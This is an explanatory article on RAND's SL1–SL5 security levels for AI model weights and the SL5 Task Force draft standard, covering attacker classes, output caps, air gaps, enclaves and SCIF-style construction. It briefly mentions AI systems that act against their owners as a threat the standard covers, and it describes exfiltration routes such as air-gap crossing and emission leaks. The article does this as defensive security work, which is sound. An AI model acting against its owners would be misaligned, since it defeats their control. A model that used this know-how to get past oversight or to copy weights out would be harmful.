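# Do the highest AI weight-security levels require fortified, military-guarded facilities?

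## The security levels and the attackers they are meant to stop

Security levels for AI model weights are a scale from SL1 to SL5 for grading how well an AI developer protects its trained models from theft. RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, introduced the scale in 2024, and security engineers and journalists have since adopted it as shorthand. Each level is meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the level below it, from amateurs at SL1 to the few operations that the most capable states care about most at SL5. SL5 therefore raises the question of fortified sites and armed guards, and whether it requires them depends on what its designers wanted to protect and from whom.

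### What a thief gets

The weights of an AI model, such as those behind today's chatbots, are the very large set of numbers adjusted during training until the model's outputs fit its training data. They hold what the model has learned, and in the largest models they fill terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrates on weights because they are the product of all the computing power, data and engineering improvements that make a model expensive to build. Estimates at the time put training costs at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

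Anyone who wants to reproduce such a model has to assemble all of that again, but someone who steals the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of the calculations that use the weights. RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) and thought that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. A stolen copy is usable almost at once. A lone hacker might lack the hardware to run a model whose weights take up several terabytes, but a state would not.

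Someone who steals the weights also escapes the developer's controls. A company that serves its model over the internet can filter requests, log them and close accounts. In April 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an outside tip alerted Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which lets software send requests to a model. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The path had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took the weights. Had the contractors copied them, Anthropic could not have cut off their access. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.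 Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers also lose control of weights they publish on purpose.

Security specialists divide protection into confidentiality (keeping something secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping it working). Copying the weights breaches confidentiality, and the owner, who still has the model, may not notice the theft for years. Blowing up the data centre breaches availability. The owner knows at once and loses the use of the machines, but the attacker gets no copy.

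A remedy for one of these losses can make the other more likely. A spare copy of the weights in another city protects a developer against losing them to fire or bombing, but it also gives a spy another target, and RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the routes a thief can take. A backup also restores only the weights, so a developer whose data centre is wrecked may have nowhere to run its model.

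### Five classes of attacker, five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the skill, money and access behind their operations. Each class includes the abilities of every class below it. A security level is whatever protection will hold against the class with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|
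| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; more experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | OC2: professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | World-renowned criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
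| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

RAND's definition of SL5, the highest level, gives a weaker assurance than its definitions of the lower levels. It says that an SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions", and it uses the same "can likely thwart" for SL1, SL2 and SL3. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" conducted "by the top cyber-capable institutions". Even if that claim is sound, "most" allows for some operations to succeed, so a developer that reached SL5 could not honestly say that no state would ever get its weights.

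SL4 and SL5 also differ more in how highly the attacker prioritizes the target than in who the attacker is. RAND describes OC4 operations as ones that the top cyber-capable nations can execute more than 100 times a year, and OC5 operations as ones they can execute only a handful of times a year. The same intelligence agency can therefore fall into either class, so a developer choosing between SL4 and SL5 has to guess how highly that agency prioritizes it.

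The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group drafting a standard for the top level, uses figures from RAND's definition of OC5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. The operation lasts years, has a budget of up to $1 billion, and uses state infrastructure and access that took decades to build.

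A billion dollars among 1,000 people is a million each, which over several years covers little more than salaries, so the tools and access have to come from what the state already owns. RAND notes that a state can reuse an attack it has already developed for far less than the original price, so a defender who considers only the cost of building one from nothing will underestimate the threat. RAND's definition of OC5 also counts spies and specialists in physical operations among the 1,000, alongside hackers, with legal cover and the power to intercept communications. These are the resources of an intelligence service. A state could also give top priority to an attack by its air force or a missile brigade, but the definition does not describe that kind of operation.

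### How RAND built the scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts according to their description of the method, though their conclusion gives 31. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security roles. Six were government information-security specialists, six came from the wider security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats. Using the interviews and a review of published cases, the researchers listed 38 attack routes in nine categories. Most of the routes have real-world precedents. They include unpatched software, guessed passwords, bribery, bugged hardware and the reading of secrets from electromagnetic emissions.

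The experts then scored each route from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each class of attacker. A score roughly represents the likelihood that a single operation of that class could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only basic defences. A countermeasure enters the scale at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the route it blocks. If a route scores 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 and 3 for OC4, its countermeasure enters at SL4. Eight of the 38 routes had a similar profile, feasible only for states. The researchers adjusted the result through rounds of consultation and added redundancy at higher levels, with two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

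RAND gives a benchmark for each level, a list of measures it estimates to be the minimum for reaching that level. It says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A level is defined by an outcome, that attackers of a given class usually fail, and the benchmark is an informed guess at how to achieve it. A developer could implement every measure on the SL5 list and still lose its weights to an OC5 operation, or reach the same protection with different measures. Showing that SL5 requires soldiers or thick concrete would mean showing that nothing cheaper stops an OC5 theft.

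RAND also limits its scope to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, setting aside integrity and availability, though it calls them important. Its list of attack routes includes "armed break-in" and even "military takeover" as ways of getting hold of the weights, but not bombing the building, which would not give the attacker a copy. Most of its analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign nation trying to take the weights secretly, and RAND warns that companies will find security significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. Under the SL5 benchmark, developers should put security well ahead of availability, for example by refusing to connect an outside device to the isolated network when a critical production system breaks down.

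The experts converged on the SL1 and SL2 benchmarks and differed over the details of SL3. They disagreed widely about what it would take to provide the protection intended at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was sufficient against every attacker, which would make much of SL5 a needless expense. Others held that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. RAND's benchmark is a synthesis that falls between these views, and RAND cautions that including a recommendation in the report does not mean that every expert supported it.

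The experts' opinions varied relatively little on ordinary digital attacks but a great deal on physical access, human spying, supply chains and covert listening, because academics study these less and fewer attackers use them. The SL5 benchmark's call for heavier guarding therefore rests on expert judgement in one of the areas where the experts disagreed most. They also found it easier to agree on which measures belonged in a benchmark than on which ones provided most of the protection.

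RAND wrote in 2024, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Several measures on the SL5 list still had to be developed, though RAND left out any that would need novel research. It expected that realising all of them would take help from the national security community.

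### Where the companies stand

Press reports from late 2026 place the leading developers about two levels below the top. On 4 December, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify this, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Some retellings made stronger claims. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) put both companies below SL3, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) reported more broadly that they lack sufficient protection against sophisticated attacks by China and other state-backed hackers.

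Two anonymous sources are weak evidence for a precise grade. The general picture is easier to believe, because in August 2026 RAND was still working out how a developer should reach SL3, the middle of the scale. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks the level down into 262 controls that a company could put in place step by step over six to 12 months to counter 31 highly feasible attack routes. There would be less need for such a manual if SL3 were already routine among frontier developers.

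AI companies are preparing for stronger opponents. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic have been recruiting from American intelligence agencies. The article cites the chief executive of Strider, an intelligence firm, who says that spies target big technology companies the same way they target countries.

Few developers have committed to RAND's levels by name. When RAND wrote its report, Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, voluntary documents that match a model's dangerous capabilities to safeguards. RAND judged that such policies did not yet include concrete security plans, and proposed its levels partly to fill that gap. Google DeepMind drew on the levels most directly. The 2025 editions of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended protection in line with named RAND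 levels, from SL2 for some capabilities up to SL4 for models able to automate AI research. Anthropic based its policy on its own AI Safety Levels (ASL), and its ASL-3 security standard lists the groups of attackers it covers and excludes others. OpenAI graded capabilities as High or Critical.

"ASL-3" and "SL3" are easily confused. ASL-3 is Anthropic's label for the safeguards it requires once a model is sufficiently dangerous, whereas SL3 is RAND's label for systems that can withstand a certain class of attacker. A news story that puts Anthropic or OpenAI at SL3 reports an outside assessor's rating on RAND's scale, not whether either company has kept its own promises.

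### The draft standard for SL5

RAND described the top level but left others to work out how to build it. The SL5 Task Force, based at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, began that work in March 2025. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead the task force, and in March 2026 they published version 0.1 of a standard with four co-authors, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio and an engineer credited only as Guy. About 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators make up the technical track behind it. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement of everything in the document.

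The Task Force wants AI developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 of its standard therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as building facilities, ordering hardware and developing organisations. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, so that a company already using the catalogue can see what SL5 would add. They expect heavy revision. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the web edition as still version 0.1, with an update dated 4 June 2026. Thiergart's team has begun to prototype mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to her profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

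The SL5 Task Force says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice does not reach SL5, and that on the default path AI systems will likely automate AI research before anyone achieves it. This order matters because Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard mainly for AI companies close to automating their own research. They argue that at that stage, more of a model's value comes from its use inside the company than from serving customers, and rival states have strong reasons to steal the model or stop the company from having it.

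An attacker may want to deprive an owner of a model rather than steal it, and the draft standard covers that aim too. Its stated objectives are the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a developer's critical assets, whereas RAND had addressed only the confidentiality of weights. It also covers more kinds of assets, including research and software that could help a rival build a comparable model, the data going into a model (which an attacker might poison) and the text coming out (which an attacker might use to train an imitation). A later RAND report moves partly in the same direction by extending RAND's five levels and five attacker classes to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. RAND considers these much harder to contain than weights because they are scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

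Thiergart and colleagues base their construction rules on ICD 705, the US intelligence directive for rooms that hold highly classified material, and say a site should follow the applicable parts of it. Which parts apply depends on whether the developer cares mainly about stolen weights and cryptographic keys, or also about sabotage, stolen research and AI systems that act against their owners. Two sites aiming for SL5 could therefore have different construction requirements.

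The draft does not cover every threat to availability, however. Thiergart and colleagues list six ways an attacker might strike: insiders, supply-chain tampering, physical intrusion, network attacks, leaking emissions and malicious inputs to AI systems. That list covers an intruder who wrecks a server room but not a missile fired from another country, although a missile would be the quickest way to prevent a rival from using a model.

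### Three meanings of "fortified"

People who call a site fortified may mean any of three achievements, and a building can have one without the others.

Resistance to covert entry means that nobody gets in, or gets information out, unnoticed. Alarms, controlled doors, shielded rooms and visitor escorts are meant to stop a spy whose attempt fails if it is detected.

A facility resists armed entry if defenders can stop a group willing to use force before it reaches the protected room. An alarm will not deter such a group, so the barriers have to hold until enough armed defenders arrive.

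Resistance to bombardment means that a site keeps working, or at least survives, when someone attacks it with explosives from outside. Depth underground, thick structures, distance between buildings and missile defenses all help, but better door locks do not. This resistance is separate from protection against theft, since a shielded office with excellent alarms may have an ordinary roof that would not stop a bomb, and an employee may sell secrets from a deep bunker.

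The term "military-guarded" also needs care, because people tend to confuse four kinds of protection. A company can hire private guards, directly or through a contractor, and they have whatever powers the law gives private citizens and licensed security firms. Government guards are civilian officers with public authority, such as the armed police who protect some state facilities. Soldiers act under military command, and a company cannot hire them. Air defence consists of radars, interceptors and their crews, and is the only one of the four meant to stop a missile in flight.

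RAND's benchmarks already require guards at SL2, where only authorised people may enter the data centre. The guarding requirement increases at SL4 and again at SL5, the highest level, where the benchmark summary reads "increased significant guarding (compared with SL4)". That phrase does not specify whether the guards are private, public or military.

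## Network isolation and what it means for location

The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and RAND's recommendations use that size to slow theft. A thief who has broken into a server still has to copy the data out, and if the outgoing connection is slow enough, this takes months or years, during which somebody may notice. Limits on outgoing data begin at SL3, and the higher levels enforce them in other ways. These limits also affect how freely a developer can choose where to put its computers and staff.

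### Output limits at SL3 and SL4

SL3 must protect the weights from insiders, and any employee who can read the weights directly can copy them. RAND therefore wants authorised staff to work with the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult, and it describes three. A developer can offer services that its security team has vetted, such as one that accepts text and returns only the model's text. It can let researchers run any code on the weights but limit the amount of output. Or it can put the weights on an isolated network, in a room that nobody may bring storage devices into or take them out of.

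To limit output, RAND sketches a server with two channels. Researchers upload code and data through one, and results come back through the other at no more than 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour. RAND estimates that a person can read at most about 100 bits a second, or 45 KB an hour, so the limit is roughly nine times what one researcher could read without stopping. A more flexible version gives each approved researcher a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte (GB), usable at any speed, and caps the number of accounts, for example at 50.

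At SL4 the attackers include intelligence agencies, and RAND no longer relies on software to limit outgoing data. It suggests cables with limited bandwidth, because a hacker who controls a server can switch off a software limit but cannot make a slow cable carry more. The cap applies to every continuous connection out of the protected machines, whereas the SL3 limit covered only some interfaces. The yearly total should stay below a set share of the weights, such as 5 per cent, though RAND says the right threshold needs more research. A developer can draw the boundary around a single device or a whole data centre. If it chooses the data centre, its own offices are outside the boundary and must also use the slow connection.

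### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

The weights of some leading models had already reached 1 terabyte (1,000 GB) when RAND wrote in 2024. At 400 KB an hour, day and night, a thief would get about 3.5 GB a year, or 0.35 per cent of a 1-terabyte file, and would need 285 years to copy all of it. The quotas are far looser. Fifty accounts at 1 GB a month can take out 50 GB a month, so a thief who controlled all fifty would have the full terabyte in 20 months.

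However, a thief may not need the full terabyte. Models still perform decently when their weights are rounded to 4 bits each, and many models consist of separate "experts", so even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. If the developer stores its weights at 16 bits each, combining the two reduces the file to a sixteenth of its size. RAND expects thieves to find more ways to shrink the file and advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size, and preferably less. At a tenth, the fifty accounts need two months.

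| Limit | Most that can leave a 1-terabyte model in a year | Time to copy all of it | Time to copy a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3, one server at 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years |
| SL3, 50 accounts at 1 GB a month | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |
| SL4, 5 per cent of the weights a year | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5, 50 GB a month from the isolated network | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

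The SL5 allowance is numerically no stricter than the SL3 quotas and much looser than the SL4 cap. But the SL4 cap applies to traffic that flows through a cable without anyone checking each item, while several people review material before it leaves under the SL5 allowance. The reviewers therefore provide most of the protection at SL5, and the 50 GB limit is a backstop in case they make mistakes. Because the limit is fixed, it becomes tighter relative to model size as models grow.

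The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some thought them an extremely useful defence that would barely hinder legitimate work, and others thought them both ineffective and very harmful to that work. How much the limits hinder staff depends largely on what the staff are doing. The SL4 cap on a 1-terabyte model is about 12,700 bits a second, which by RAND's estimate of reading speed is enough for some 125 people to read the model's answers continuously. A researcher who wants to export the model's internal calculations for study could use up the same allowance in an afternoon. RAND also concedes that output limits may no longer be tenable if much smaller models acquire capabilities that must not spread.

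### The isolated network at SL5

For SL5, RAND recommends keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the production copies that serve users. Anything that leaves the network, including USB devices, hard drives and paper documents, needs approval from several people, and RAND expects this to happen rarely. The data must be encrypted and carried on media that are easy to destroy and hold no more than a hundredth of the full weights. Optical discs may be a good choice. For a 1-terabyte model, each disc could hold at most 10 GB, so a thief would have to get at least ten past the reviewers to steal even a tenth of the weights.

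States have crossed air gaps before. RAND's precedents include Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment. It used at least four software flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, and RAND cites press reports that a Dutch mole helped to get it inside. Researchers have also made isolated computers leak data through their internal speakers, or by turning memory modules into radio transmitters. These cases are only partly relevant to weight theft. Stuxnet could do its damage once it was inside, but a thief has to get 100 GB or more of weights back out, which would take far too long through a speaker. An encryption key could leak this way, though, because a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes. A spy who obtained an encrypted disc and then leaked its key, however slowly, could read whatever was on the disc.

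An attacker trying to get past an air gap has to rely on insiders or smuggled devices. RAND's benchmark therefore calls for frequent inspections, for example weekly, of every device on the isolated network, and bars anyone from working with the system alone. It permits outside connections only for uses critical to production. Under the benchmark, all other work with the system must be done on site, so staff who need the weights must travel to wherever the weights are.

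### Why RAND exempts production

A commercial model has to answer requests from the internet, which it cannot do from a completely isolated network. RAND assumes that leading models need to be available online, so it allows production copies outside the isolated network, but only inside a special device.

The device would be modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that holds a secret key and uses it on request without revealing it. Organisations that vouch for the identity of websites protect their most important keys in a similar way. RAND's version would hold all the weights, run the model and allow limited further training, but it would have no function for sending the weights out. RAND considers this far more robust than the other approaches it describes, because no person or group could do anything with the weights beyond a few predetermined kinds of request.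 A customer could still misuse those requests, for instance by training an imitation on the answers.

RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and left many design questions open, including how a large number of boxes would share weights during training. For now, a company that wanted to serve a model to the public at SL5 would depend on hardware that still has to be developed. If someone develops it, location will matter less for production copies. RAND expects the boxes to support on-premises deployments too, so a sealed copy could run at a customer's own site if that site met the SL4 rules.

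### Weight enclaves inside an air-gapped network

The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues prohibits all external connections to the SL5 Network and allows no publicly accessible components in it, so the network cannot host a public product. It is for developing and training models and for using them inside the company. This fits the standard's main case, a developer whose models increasingly do its research.

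Weight enclaves within the network separate the weights from most of the people. The enclaves hold the systems that need direct access to the weights for training, running the model, or studying its internal workings. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and interactive coding is banned, so a researcher cannot experiment on the weights from a terminal. On the wider network, staff can build prototypes quickly, and AI models can write and run their own experiments in confined environments.

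Each enclave has a hardware cap on how much data it can send out, even to the wider network. Thiergart and colleagues leave each developer to set the cap according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects. They suggest that developers stay under it by stripping out a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or by combining results inside and sending only the totals. They also suggest having the strongest model send out a high-level plan for an experiment, which weaker models in the wider network then carry out.

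The wider network can span several buildings in different cities, so "air-gapped" has a looser meaning here than in RAND's completely isolated network. No link leads to the internet, but data travels between sites over long-distance lines that a foreign intelligence service might tap. Isolation between sites therefore depends on encryption. The draft standard requires at least two encryption devices in series on each link, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's product does not expose the traffic.

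The rules for enclave traffic are stricter. Traffic leaving the secure area must run through hardened, alarmed conduit even if it is encrypted, whereas the US rules for SCIFs require conduit only for unencrypted traffic. Conduit is practical between neighbouring buildings but hardly between cities. For a distant office to use a model, the model's answers would presumably have to pass into the wider network inside the enclave's building and go on from there through the encryptors.

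### Training across distant sites

Under the draft standard, each enclave occupies a single facility. A developer may have enclaves in several places but may not connect them directly by network. Anything too large for the outbound cap, such as a copy of the weights, must be moved between them on encrypted physical media. While the weights are in transit, a complete copy of the model is outside any secure building, and its safety depends on the encryption and the people escorting it.

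This makes it hard to train one model at several sites at once. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on different examples and repeatedly pool their proposed corrections to the weights, known as gradients. A full set of gradients is about as large as the weights, so any cap low enough to stop a thief from taking the weights also stops the sites from exchanging gradients. Under the 5 per cent cap that RAND suggests for SL4, a single exchange for a 1-terabyte model would take 20 years.

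Couriers can carry enough data, but they deliver it infrequently. One terabyte a day averages about 93 megabits a second, the speed of a home broadband connection. The sites, however, would pool their corrections only once a day, or about 90 times in a three-month training run, while ordinary training does so many thousands of times. Thiergart and colleagues say that distributed training may be infeasible under this rule or may need very different methods. As a speculative possibility, they suggest reinforcement learning with a daily exchange of gradients by physical media. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, so each site could do much useful work between deliveries.

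They also list as an open question whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a leading state, even with several approved encryptors in series, and they ask for evidence either way. If it can be done, they may relax the rule and let enclaves in different states train together. Their draft already relies on such encryptors to protect everything else that passes between sites. A failure there would expose research and messages, which is serious, but a failure on a fast link between enclaves could expose the whole model.

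### Where the buildings can stand

All of these measures, including air gaps and slow cables, work as well in a city centre as in a remote area. Thiergart and colleagues give San Francisco as an example location for an office on the SL5 Network, provided the office meets all the SL5 requirements, including the construction rules. A developer could therefore satisfy the draft standard's isolation rules without moving its researchers to a remote compound.

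A developer meeting the highest security levels would have less choice about its data centres. Even at SL4, RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet the isolation rules, although a more specialised provider might, and it rejects any arrangement that does not give the developer's hardware at least a separate room. At SL5, the draft standard requires a developer to train its largest model within one facility, which needs enough space and electricity for all the chips. That will often mean a site outside a city, though because of the power supply and the price of land rather than the security rules. The developer can put other enclaves elsewhere for separate jobs, such as running finished models, and each only has to be large enough for its own job. The most valuable computing therefore ends up in a few places, which also gives a hostile state fewer places to attack.

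### Where the staff can work

Output limits don't protect ideas, because the idea behind a new training method might fit on a page, and a limit of 400 KB an hour would let a spy send out a 65,000-word book every hour. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), RAND's later report on the know-how behind AI progress, therefore concentrates on where people work and whom they talk to. It draws on ratings and comments from 20 specialists, collected through a workshop and worksheets, and on interviews with eight experts. Its levels run from ISL1 to ISL5 ("insight security level").

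At ISL4, staff may work remotely only from a small set of approved, fixed office locations, not from hotels or shared workspaces. They need advance approval for foreign travel, and buildings where people handle protected insights have no Wi-Fi. At ISL5, staff may not work remotely at all, and they may discuss the insights only in approved secure places, whether by email or in private conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list travel restrictions and onsite living quarters among the ISL5 measures, though elsewhere they describe the living quarters as only a potential requirement.

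Of the isolation measures in these frameworks, the living quarters come closest to the popular picture of a closed compound. They are meant to limit whom researchers meet and what they let slip, and would do so in a city building too. A developer can also reach a high level for its weights without such quarters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say an organisation might reasonably aim for the fourth level for its weights and the second for its insights, if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. They call their framework descriptive, meaning it sets out what a given level of protection would take and leaves developers to decide whether they want it.

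ISL5 would heavily burden research even if nobody lived on site. Staff working in one of the most sensitive compartments (groups of insights that only named people may see) would have no access to the others, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Some of the specialists with a background in traditional cybersecurity questioned whether the advanced physical protections were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against states. The specialists generally accepted that the strictest measures would greatly reduce productivity, but differed over whether particular companies had secrets that justified the loss.

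### Would any company accept this?

There are reasons to doubt that an AI company would ever work this way. Its researchers are used to testing ideas on a model within minutes, but the enclave rules would make them submit code for testing and signing first. RAND notes that many existing ways of working with weights, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, do not satisfy its rules even at SL3. At SL5, RAND wants companies to put security ahead of keeping systems running and to have no way of recovering a lost key. Some of its experts insisted that a company could not secure its weights without cutting the number of people with access to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

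Companies may be less likely to refuse network isolation openly than to adopt a weaker version of it. A natural way to do this would be to use the exception for production-critical connections in RAND's benchmark. A company that earns its income from online services could call many of its connections production-critical and still describe its network as isolated.

Preparing early, as the Task Force proposes, addresses part of this objection. A company that has six months to make the switch can operate as usual until it decides that it needs SL5. Isolation may also do less damage to a company's business by then. Cutting a model off from the internet is ruinous for a business that sells access to it, but much less so for one that gets most of the value from using the model in its own research, which is the kind of developer Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. They also allow city offices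 and free experimentation outside the enclaves, which keeps some of the convenience. Still, they acknowledge that some of their requirements depart significantly from current practice.

Their argument is most persuasive for things that take years to change, such as chips. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can shut out the computer they are attached to, even if an attacker controls it, and they say current commercial chips do not fully provide this. Hardware security features take years to develop, so an AI developer that waits until it needs them will be too late to influence the design.

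Determined managers can rewrite access rules and retrain staff in six months, so a company could put off those changes and keep the option of SL5. The location of its chips is harder to change. A developer that has spread its chips over several distant data centres, each too small to train its best model alone, cannot bring them together in six months. If the rule against connecting enclaves stands, the developer could not train that model at SL5 in the usual way.

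## Walls, shielding and alarms

Buildings, like chips, take years to change, so Thiergart and colleagues wrote construction rules into the first version of their draft. They divide a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Red Zones hold everything on the SL5 Network, from the servers in a weight enclave to a researcher's desk in a San Francisco office. Black Zones may be in the same building but have no network path to protected information. The draft describes Red Zones as "physically hardened environments", but it takes its construction rules from ICD 705, the US directive for SCIFs, many of which are rooms in ordinary office buildings.

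### What a Red Zone keeps out

A Red Zone must be a complete shell, with no gaps between walls, floor and ceiling. In many offices the partitions stop at the suspended ceiling, so an intruder can lift a tile and climb over. The requirement is modeled on the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), the manual for putting ICD 705 into practice, which requires SCIF walls to be finished from the true floor to the true ceiling. Thiergart and colleagues keep some of the manual's rules and tighten others.

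| Measure | Attack it answers | SCIF manual, sites in the US | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken walls, floor and ceiling | Climbing or cutting in unnoticed | Required | Required |
| No windows | Watching or listening through the glass | Builders should minimise windows | Prohibited unless safety codes demand them |
| Sound attenuation | Overhearing talk from outside | Required where people discuss secrets | Required |
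| Protected openings for air, power and pipes | Crawling in through a duct | Bars or grilles on most large openings | Openings must not weaken the shell |
| Radio shielding | Reading data from electromagnetic emissions | Where a specialist directs it | Required |
| Hardened, alarmed conduit | Tapping a cable between buildings | Unencrypted traffic only | All weight-enclave traffic |
| Double-door entry | Following an authorised person in | Encouraged, for privacy and sound | Required at every entrance |
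| Door and motion sensors | Entering while nobody is there | Required | Required |

The sound rules alone would not stop an OC5 attacker. At the lower of the two permitted grades, a person outside can faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says the rules guard against accidental overhearing and are not intended to defeat "deliberate technical interception", which is how a state's intelligence service would listen. The SL5 draft partly addresses this by banning wireless devices, cameras and microphones from Red Zones, so a spy would have to smuggle in a bug. Sound matters mostly in the offices, where researchers discuss their ideas, because few conversations take place in server halls.

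Emissions are a danger in both places. A computer's electrical activity varies with the data it is handling, and some of that variation escapes as a faint radio signal or travels back along the power line. TEMPEST measures block both routes with metal shielding around the room and equipment that smooths the power supply. The main danger is to encryption keys, as with leaks across an air gap. A receiver in the car park that recovered 1,000 bits a second would collect a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second, but would need more than 250 years for a terabyte of weights.

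Systems that process the weights also need shielded rack enclosures, which are metal cabinets built to a US National Security Agency specification. These cabinets protect against a receiver planted inside the room, which shielding around the room cannot do. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided how much the cabinets must weaken a signal, and they leave open whether the full specification is necessary.

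The alarms must detect an intruder who moves carefully. Under the SCIF manual, testers cross the room four steps at a time, at one step a second, and the motion sensors must respond to at least three of every four attempts. A door sensor must trigger before the door has opened by more than its own thickness. If the alarm system stops working, cleared staff must occupy the room until it works again, unless guards continuously watch the outside.

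### Plasterboard, plywood and steel mesh

The SCIF manual suggests three wall designs, any of which an office builder could put up. Wall A is three layers of plasterboard, each five-eighths of an inch (16 mm) thick, on metal or wooden studs with sound-absorbing material in the cavity. Wall B adds a steel mesh fixed to the studs, and Wall C adds a half-inch sheet of plywood. An existing brick, concrete or cinder-block wall is acceptable if it is at least as substantial.

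Wall A is enough for a SCIF whose users lock everything in approved safes when they leave. A SCIF where material is left out needs Wall B or Wall C, unless the site has "security in depth" and the official who accredits the room approves Wall A. Security in depth means other layers of protection that make it more likely that somebody detects an intruder before he reaches the room, such as a fenced compound with a controlled gate, or an office building with its own alarms and controls on its lifts and stairs. A SCIF in an office tower may therefore be separated from its neighbours only by plasterboard.

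Running servers can't be locked in a safe at night, so a weight enclave resembles a room where classified material is left out overnight. Under unmodified SCIF rules, it would need mesh or plywood in its walls, a controlled site around it, or cleared staff inside at all hours. A large data centre will normally already have a fence and a gate, so its owner could build Wall A, which has neither mesh nor plywood, and still comply with the manual.

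These walls offer a little resistance to force. For SCIFs abroad, the manual calls for five minutes of protection against forced entry in several cases and refers builders to Walls B and C. Such a wall helps if someone responds to the alarm within that time, so its value against an armed group depends on the guards. The manual's strongest construction is the vault, which has at least eight inches (20 cm) of reinforced concrete on every side, or quarter-inch steel plate where the building's structure does not allow concrete. In the foreign locations with the highest threat ratings, material that isn't locked away must be kept in a vault.

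A Red Zone is hardened against covert entry. It may delay armed entry by a few minutes, but its construction rules contain no requirement about explosions. Eight inches of concrete would give more shelter from a blast than plasterboard, but the manual gives vault walls no blast rating, and Thiergart and colleagues do not ask for vaults. A developer could satisfy the draft with either thick concrete or plasterboard.

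### Fire, power and cooling

The draft's section on physical and environmental protection contains three controls. One requires cleared staff to escort anyone who lacks the highest clearance. Another requires a vestibule at every entrance, with two sets of interlocking doors and sensors to stop one person slipping in behind another. The third requires the TEMPEST measures. Neither these controls nor the chapter on construction deals with blast, fire or the loss of power and cooling. That chapter discusses pipes, ducts and power lines only as holes in the shell or as routes by which information might leak.

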